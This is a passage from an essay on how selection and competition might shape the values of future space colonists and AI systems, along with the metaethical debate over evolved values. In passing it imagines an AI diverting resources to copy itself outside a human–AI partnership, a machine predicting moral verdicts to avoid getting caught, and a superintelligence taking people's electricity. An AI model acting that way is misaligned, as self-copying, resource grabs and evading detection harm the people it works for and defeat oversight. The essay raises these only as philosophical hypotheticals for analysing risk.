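where R is the resources a colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. With resources of a million units, seeds that cost 1,000 each, and one survivor in every 1,000, G is exactly 1. If a colony could found two others, its lineage could launch sooner or aim further, still replace itself, and pull ahead. At the front, colonists therefore turn any surplus into speed until G falls to 1.

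Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. In a later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says frontier life would be as hard as the lives of most wild animals, though he thinks the colonists could still find happiness and nobility in it.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, had used selection to argue for the opposite conclusion. They thought that violent civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons and leave the galaxy to the peaceful ones. But they admitted that the peacefulness would have to extend "with very high precision" to every state and every individual. One expansionist group that avoided destroying itself would be enough to start Hanson's race.

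Neither side has much evidence. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that local matter was intercepting less than 1% of each star's light. Hanson's model can explain this, because colonists in a hurry would ignore resources that support only slow growth, but so can the hypothesis that nobody is there. In 2008 he estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, which is a more modest claim than people often make when they cite his theory as a description of the fate of the universe.

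His assumptions include stable personalities, many generations and enough variety for selection to work on. These resemble Lewontin's conditions. To protect a value from selection, agents would have to make one of those conditions false for that value.

### Forbidding the race

The most direct remedy is a singleton, a single decision-maker powerful enough to prevent competition at the highest level. It could be a world government or one very powerful AI. It might let people compete at chess or in selling shoes while banning them from copying themselves without limit. Bostrom considers a singleton the main hope of controlling evolution. Alexander hopes for a similar "Gardener" that would look after human values, but he doubts that an ordinary authoritarian state could do this, because it would probably lose to foreign civilisations that accepted fewer restraints.

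A singleton would have to act early. Hanson argues that while the home economy is still growing and inventing quickly, the singleton can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Suppose a rogue probe leaves at half the speed of light, and a century later the singleton launches one at 0.6 of the speed of light. The rogue is 50 light-years ahead, and the pursuer gains a tenth of a light-year every year, so it catches up after 500 years. If technology has stopped improving and both probes travel at the same speed, the pursuer never catches up.

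The singleton would also have to prevent its own officials and colonies from changing their minds. If it ruled 1,000 colonies, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking away per century, the chance that at least one would do so in the first century would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In Hanson's example of successful control, every colonist would have to work for a million years to stop any change of personality in neighbours, descendants and future selves. That might be feasible for an AI that could inspect its copies, but for people it would require extraordinary surveillance.

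A singleton ends selection whether its goals are good or bad. Before one exists, however, the rivalry to become it could be unusually bitter, because the winner would gain enormous power. Rivals might prefer to share that power, but Fearon's problem of trust would be at its worst, since nobody could afterwards force the winner to keep a promise.

### Copying goals without error

Selection needs variation, and machines could remove some of it by copying their goals exactly. Suppose a probe stores its goals in a billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being miscopied. A single copy would contain about 1,000 errors. If the probe instead carries three copies and takes the majority value of each bit, a bit is wrong only when at least two copies have an error there. If errors in the copies are independent, the probability of this is about 3 in a trillion for each bit, and the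 chance of even one error anywhere in the goals is about 0.3%.

Error correction would stop a lineage of music lovers from producing a mutant that cared only about growth, but it wouldn't affect a neighbouring lineage that had cared only about growth from the start. Exact copying would make selection between the two more reliable, because selection requires inheritance. Even if both lineages in the table copied their goals perfectly for 10,000 periods, the music lovers would still end up with 0.006% of the total. Error correction ends selection among values only if everyone starts with the same values or one lineage has already won.

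Goals can also drift even when every bit stays intact. An agent told to promote happiness will learn more about minds over a million years, and may come to mean something different by the word. Some agents now deliberately rewrite their own code, which adds another source of change. Omohundro's chess robot would refuse a change that led to less chess, but only if it recognised that the change would have that effect. A system whose goals are spread across billions of weights may be unable to tell which of its improvements will affect those goals.

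An agent could store a readable statement of its goals and check every successor against it, which would catch large departures. But the check would depend on how the agent interpreted the statement, and two colonies out of contact for thousands of years might interpret it differently. Their successors would inherit those differences, and selection could act on them.

### Racing now and spending later

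Colonists who value something other than speed could still compete in Hanson's race, even though it seems to leave no room for them. A colonist who wants a galaxy full of concerts can see as well as anyone that she needs the galaxy first. She can travel as fast as her rivals and save all the music for the end, so her love of music puts her at almost no disadvantage.

Carl Shulman made this argument by comparing two civilisations, one that wants happy lives and one that wants only to expand. The first can expand just as the second does until both reach the most distant galaxies they can, then use its share to create happy lives. The instructions to make this switch would take up a tiny part of a probe's memory. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind its rival after 10 billion light-years, and chance differences in the distances between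 stars would matter far more.

The race has to stop because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. In an endless race, even a difference of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive. The limit also weakens the argument from comparing 2% and 1.9% growth. If a lineage could reach at most 10⁴⁰ times what it started with, growing at 2% would get it there after about 4,650 periods. A lineage growing at 1.9% would by then have about 1% of the combined total. That is a heavy loss, but 1% of everything within reach could still support a lot of music, and a patient lineage would lose much less.

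Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a more general version the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that a group can copy any strategy that another group with similar resources uses to gain influence over the future, and use it for its own ends. If people who cared about human values began with 99% of the world's resources, they could copy the best strategies of the other 1% and expect to keep roughly that share. Christiano presents this as an assumption to examine, and it can fail in several ways.

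Some values concern how one behaves along the way. A lineage that values honesty can't lie while it spreads across the galaxy and become honest when it arrives, because the lies are part of what it wanted to avoid. A lineage that wants no slavery can't use slaves to build its probes and free them afterwards. Other values have a deadline, such as keeping alive the people who exist now. A group that needs clean air also can't copy a rival's threat to poison the atmosphere if the rival is a machine that doesn't breathe. Agents that care only about the final outcome have an advantage when patience is required, so a race among patient agents could still select against scruples.

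Waiting might also change a lineage's goals. Just as people may have come to want status for its own sake, a lineage that behaved like its rivals for a billion years might forget why it was expanding. Digital goals are better protected than human ones, since error correction can preserve an instruction that nobody has used for ages. But someone still has to decide when to stop expanding and act on that instruction, and may see a reason to grow a little more first.

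Hanson finds that selection acts only weakly against colonists who leave a few resources behind at each star. Suppose one lineage sends everything onwards from each star, while another leaves a thousandth of its resources with a few settlers and so sends out a thousandth fewer seeds. After 1,000 generations, the second lineage has about 37% as many colonies at the front as the first, but it also has settlers at all the stars it passed. Hanson expects defending a settled star to take far fewer resources than conquering it, so the settlers can stay and fill the abandoned systems nearby. Most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the front, and what happened there would depend on what those who chose to stay wanted. Hanson leaves open whether some selection would later resume among the settlers.

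Patience is a fairly good answer to the claim that selection must destroy every value except growth, but it does little to reduce rivalry. A patient agent that loves music would seize the same stars as one that wants only to expand, and anyone in the way would find it hard to tell them apart. Two patient rivals would have reason to agree to slow down and waste less, since each would want the resources later. To keep the agreement, they would need a way to check on probes already light-years away.

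### Becoming one individual

Rivals have sometimes ended their competition by merging. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into bodies, and some insects into colonies that reproduce as units. Biologists call these events major transitions in individuality. The parts mostly stop reproducing independently, so each can leave descendants only if the whole does.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment that shows how selection on groups can restrain competition within them. It used two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, and the green strain grew faster. The experimenters put equal mixtures into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and started two new wells from each, using about 100 cells per new well. When they chose at random, the green strain had taken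 over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, which looks yellow, both strains survived.

The red cells survived because the experimenters kept discarding the wells where they were losing. Rainey calls this kind of outside structure a scaffold, and expects that with enough time selection would favour strains that depended on each other and no longer needed it. The experiment did not run long enough to show this, so it is stronger evidence that a regulator can keep a partnership going than that the partners would do so by themselves.

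Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence on AI might lead to a similar union. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of their article, suggests that humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled the information. Rainey suggests that people and AI could become partners of this kind if each child received an AI system copied from those its parents had used. Families whose systems helped them raise more children would then pass on both their genes and their software.

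Whether such a union would end rivalry between its members depends on whether either can reproduce outside it. Suppose a human–AI pair normally leaves two descendant pairs, but the AI can divert resources, which cuts the number to 1.5. If the AI can copy itself only through the pair, diverting resources leaves it with 1.5 copies instead of 2, so selection opposes the diversion. If the diverted resources also let it make one extra copy outside the pair, it has 2.5 copies, and selection favours the diversion.

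Software can be copied far more easily than a mitochondrion, the energy-producing part of a cell, can live independently. One AI model may also serve millions of unrelated people, and companies replace models many times in a human generation. Present arrangements between humans and AI therefore look little like a shared line of descent. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, finds it still unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could undergo a major transition in individuality. Even if they did, they might not form a single mind, and Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats what would make them one as a separate question.

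The terms of the merger matter too. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that joined another microbe and lost most of their genes, while their partner's descendants came to control the cell. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate, even though they created the other partner. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that a transition of this kind would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier ones had produced more complex and stable forms of life. Those forms of life may have benefited as wholes, but someone who values making their own decisions has reason to ask how much independence their parts lost.

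### Rivalry between larger units

Unions of humans and machines could compete with one another, just as wolves fight other wolves even though the cells inside each wolf cooperate. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* gives the example of companies, which already compete but seldom have offspring that resemble them. If a company stored its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, it could copy that system into a new business with new staff. Markets would then select among lineages of companies. Employees would probably keep their jobs to the extent that they went along with the system, so the rivalry between companies would shape the people inside them.

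Settlements in space might become even larger units. An essay in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that colonising the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the writer Phil Torres, argues that his similar picture of a war of all against all is largely flawed. Hanson's assumptions give some support to each side. If defending a settled star takes few resources, nobody gains much by invading it. But he allows that weapons able to destroy a distant settlement might be practical to build, and a frightened neighbour could have reason to use one even if it gained no territory.

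A union of all agents, or singleton, would have no outside rivals, but it would have to keep its own parts from breaking away. Bodies face a similar problem, and they still get cancer after hundreds of millions of years of evolving controls on cell division. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumours that began in one animal now spread between hosts as separate lineages.

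## What the contingency of motives means for ethics

If our motives come from a particular history, a different history might have given us a different sense of right and wrong. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Worker bees do kill their brothers, the drones, and Darwin thought this benefited the hive.

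He believed that these people would still have a conscience, because any animal with strong social instincts would acquire one once its intellect was about as developed as ours. If a hungry animal steals a companion's food, the hunger soon passes and is hard to recall vividly, but the attachment to the companion remains, so remembering the theft is painful. Once the animals can talk, they can tell one another how to behave, and habit makes them readier to obey. This process does not determine what the social instincts demand. A woman raised like a bee who spared her brother in a moment of fondness might feel the remorse that we would feel after killing him.

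The Darwin Correspondence Project records that The Times condemned Darwin's theory for undermining social order. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected, more interestingly, that a "superior bee" would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied that people had often limited their numbers by killing infant girls. So intelligence like ours has not reliably led to milder methods, though more reflection might.

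Darwin explained how such people would come to see the killings as a duty. His explanation would be the same whether they were right, they were wrong, or there was no moral truth about the matter. It also doesn't apply to every intelligent mind. Omohundro's chess robot has one goal and no companions, so it has no lasting attachment that a passing temptation could override. A chatbot may write movingly about remorse, but it could have learnt to do that from human writing, without anything like the process Darwin described.

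### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street used the contingency of our values to attack realism about value. Realists hold that some truths about what is good, or about what we have reason to do, don't depend on anyone's attitudes, even the attitudes people would have after careful reflection. Antirealists hold that such truths depend on our attitudes in some way. The argument of Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, runs roughly as follows:

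1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. A realist must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the truth about value, or that it led us towards the truth.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, most of our judgements about value are probably wrong.
4. If it led us towards the truth, that is a scientific claim, and a better scientific explanation of our values is available.
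5. So realists must accept either an implausible scepticism or bad science.

As evidence for the first step, Street lists judgements that people make in almost every culture, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should repay kindness. We could have believed the reverse, but creatures that did would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have helped them. Street thinks that selection shaped simple feelings about what a situation calls for, and that these feelings influenced our considered opinions, though she doesn't claim that genes determine those opinions. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they should kill another male's offspring, and females might not hold it against them.

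Lewontin doubts that particular features of modern society can be traced to selection, but this does little to weaken Street's argument, which requires only that selection shaped our values in broad outline. It would be surprising if selection had played no part in making parents care about their children.

If selection had nothing to do with the truth, as some realists say, then our values could be true only by luck, just as a boat steered by wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. One could object that people have spent thousands of years correcting their values by reflection. Street answers that we can assess a value only by relying on other values, which selection influenced too. Comparing our values can reveal one that conflicts with the rest, but it won't reveal an error that all of them share.

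Realists who say that selection led us towards truths about value have to explain why believing those truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Noticing predators helped because predators ate people who overlooked them, so the explanation has to mention predators. But believing that one should look after one's children helped because people with this belief looked after their children and so left more of them, which would have happened whether or not the belief was true. Street adds that her explanation also covers the common belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group. Many people now reject that belief, so a realist can hardly say that it spread because it was true.

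Street's own solution is antirealism. On one version, a judgement about what someone has reason to do is true if it would survive that person's reflection on all their values together. It is then no coincidence that breaking a bone is bad and that selection led us to think so, because selection gave us the attitude that makes the judgement true if it survives reflection. People can still be wrong about value. Someone who looks down on outsiders, for example, is mistaken if reflecting on the rest of his values would lead him to stop.

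### How realists reply

Some moral realists defend the claim that natural selection tracked moral truth. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to this claim fail.

Others say that selection could have led us to true beliefs without tracking the truth. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) uses the example of pain. If pain is bad, selection gave us a true belief by making us avoid injuries, which hurt and also reduce the number of offspring we have. If pain isn't bad, our beliefs about value are seriously wrong, but they would be wrong however we had evolved. He concludes that Street's dilemma gives realists no new reason to worry in either case.

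This may seem to assume what it needs to prove. Defenders of similar replies answer that we also can't show our eyesight to be reliable without trusting some of what we see. The comparison is reasonable, but the people in Darwin's example could make the same reply. They could say that if killing one's brothers is a duty, then selection gave them a true belief as well. If realism is true, at least one of the two species must be mistaken, and neither can use this reply to find out which.

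Another reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a set of seminar notes, describes the common complaint that it would also refute realism about reasons for belief. Our reasons for believing that the Earth is round would then depend on our attitudes, which is harder to accept than the same claim about our reasons for acting. Street thinks that her argument probably extends this far, so the complaint won't persuade her, though it may persuade people who were undecided.

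The most ambitious reply uses evolution to choose between moral theories. Sidgwick could not decide between rational egoism, on which each person should pursue only their own good, and universal benevolence, on which everyone's good matters equally. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolution settles the question in favour of benevolence. Selection readily explains our intuitions that we should favour ourselves and our families, which makes those intuitions suspect. They think it can't explain belief in complete impartiality, which they attribute to a general capacity for reason.

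Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that universal benevolence gives no guidance until we know what is good for people. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need to say that suffering is bad, but hardly any belief is easier to explain by evolution. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit favouring one's children, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. And if reflection can restore our confidence in that belief, it might also restore our confidence in favouring our children. Kahane also doubts that selection explains strict egoism, since egoism would have served our ancestors badly in small, close-knit groups.

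A species of clones would weaken the case for impartiality further. By Hamilton's rule, selection would favour helping another member whenever the helper lost fewer offspring than the other gained. The rule is impartial within the species, although it concerns offspring rather than happiness and doesn't extend to other species. Philosophers among the clones could explain away their belief in impartiality just as de Lazari-Radek and Singer explain away our partiality. As Kahane says, such explanations can remove our justification for a belief but can't show that the belief is false, so humans could be justified in believing the same principle that clones had reason to doubt.

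Crisp (2025) revisits de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument and reaches a more sceptical position than they do. He still finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarian reasons, partly because egoism depends on assumptions about what makes someone the same person over time.

### Whether other minds would agree with us

Street says that a dilemma like her Darwinian one arises for any cause that strongly influences what we value, provided that we can explain its influence without mentioning truths about value. Training an AI system is plausibly such a cause, so a machine doesn't gain a clearer view of morality just by lacking an evolutionary history. If developers reward a model for being kind, we can explain its kindness by the rewards, and we could explain cruelty equally well if they had rewarded that instead.

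On Street's view, there is no general reason to expect minds with different histories to share our values, because two minds that begin with different attitudes may each reflect perfectly and still reach different values. Street imagines two communities that use the word "good" for different natural properties. If each community's attitudes fix what its word means, the two communities mean different things by "good" and neither is mistaken. They might still agree about a good deal, because similar problems could lead to similar rules. For example, any creatures that deal with one another repeatedly have reason to punish cheats.

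A realist has more reason to hope for agreement, but realism alone doesn't guarantee it. There could be moral truths that some or all minds cannot discover.

Moral agreement between minds would be stronger evidence that they can discover moral truths if they had reached their views independently. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that intelligent minds can discover moral truths. If they can, an alien species has a 90% chance of accepting universal benevolence. If they can't, the chance is 30%. Meeting one alien species that accepts it should then raise this person's estimate from 50% to 75%. A language model trained on human books might be equally likely to accept universal benevolence in either case, and then its agreement should leave the estimate at 50%.

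Even a machine that knew the moral truth might not act on it. To get from belief to behaviour, many people rely on motivational internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If you sincerely judge that you ought to repay a debt, an internalist says, you must have at least some motivation to repay it. Externalists think that you could know you ought to repay it and not care at all. The argument that a superintelligence would be good then goes like this:

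1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would discover the important ones.
3. Anyone who judges that an act is wrong has some motivation not to do it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motivation would outweigh any motivation to do the act.
5. So a superintelligence would not do what is wrong.

Internalism supplies only the third step. People who think they ought to give more to charity usually feel some motivation to do so, but many still spend the money on holidays. A machine might likewise feel a slight reluctance to take our electricity but take it anyway.

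Internalists can also say that a machine that isn't moved at all doesn't really judge the act to be wrong and only knows that people call it wrong. This saves their theory but doesn't make the machine any safer. It could predict every moral verdict that a wise person would give, and use the predictions to avoid getting caught.

In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung rejects the argument from realism and internalism and defends the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He thinks a superintelligence with a bad goal would usually keep it, however good it was at moral judgement. This is Omohundro's argument about protecting goals, and by itself it doesn't answer a committed internalist, who would say that a moral judgement brings a new motive whether or not the old goal favours having one. The outcome would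 then depend on which motive was stronger, and philosophical argument is unlikely to settle that. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* sets moral realism aside partly because evidence can't currently resolve disputes about it.

Agreement about morality would not necessarily end rivalry either. Suppose a power station could support either a thousand comfortable people or a million equally happy digital minds. A machine that accepted universal benevolence and believed these figures would have a moral reason to take the electricity from the people. It would not want to dominate them and might regret the harm. The people could object that they were entitled to favour themselves and their children, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument is meant to discredit this kind of intuition.

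### From "natural" to "good"

Some people think that if competition is natural, it must be good. Spencer saw competition as a law of progress, and accelerationists want to promote a tendency they find in thermodynamics. The biologist T. H. Huxley attacked this kind of reasoning in a lecture at Oxford in 1893. *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* (The New Atlantis, 2015) calls the lecture the classic case against social Darwinism.

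Huxley, in *Evolution and Ethics*, accepted that our moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that our immoral ones had too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Evolution may explain how we came to have both kinds of feeling, but it can't show which we should act on.

Huxley also blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Similarly, the AI system that survived a price war might simply be the one that used the least electricity.

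Selection need not produce the best outcome even for the competitors. In the Hawk–Dove game, selection leads to a mixed population in which every animal does worse than if all were Doves. The payoffs stand for offspring, so the animals do worse even by the measure that determines which strategies spread.

Huxley's most controversial claim was that society makes moral progress by "combating" the natural process. In an essay five years earlier, he had compared nature to a gladiators' show in which the strongest, the swiftest and the most cunning live to fight another day. He thought a moral person tries to limit the struggle. In his view, virtue requires people to restrain themselves and help others, and it aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Spencer was furious about the earlier essay and, according to Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*, accused Huxley of "ethical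 nihilism".

The Spectator objected in May 1893 that evolution had produced moral obligation as surely as it had produced the falcon's beak and the wolf's teeth. This is a good objection to Huxley's view that virtue is in every respect the opposite of what succeeds in nature. Hamilton and Trivers later showed how selection can lead organisms to help relatives and return favours. But the objection doesn't support the view that competition is good because it is natural. If selection produced both cooperation and ruthlessness, people who hold that view need some other reason to prefer ruthlessness.

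Even if every possible intelligence competed, it wouldn't follow that competition is good, or that objecting to it is a human prejudice. That inference assumes that whatever every intelligence does is good, and nobody has given a reason to believe this. Every intelligence with limited time and memory presumably also makes mistakes, but that doesn't make mistakes good, and the sensible response is to check one's work.

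A universal tendency would still matter in practice. If no society could get rid of rivalry, plans that depended on doing so would fail, and people would do better to limit the damage it does. Competition can also be justified by its results, as when airlines compete on safety. That defence depends on evidence about the results in each case, and it does not cover competition that makes everyone worse off.

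Street's antirealist holds that value depends on our attitudes, but judges those attitudes by whether they survive reflection, whatever their origin. So even if selection shaped our attitudes, antirealism does not revive the argument from nature by letting selection decide what is good. Hostility to outsiders and love for one's children may both be products of selection, and many people who think about them give up the first and keep the second.

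The harder case for an antirealist is a mind that reflected on all its attitudes and still wanted to dominate everyone else. On Street's view, we could not say that it had overlooked a truth about value, but we would still have strong reason, by our own values, to stop it. A realist could say that the mind was mistaken, but if the mind did not care about being mistaken, the realist would have to stop it the same way an antirealist would.
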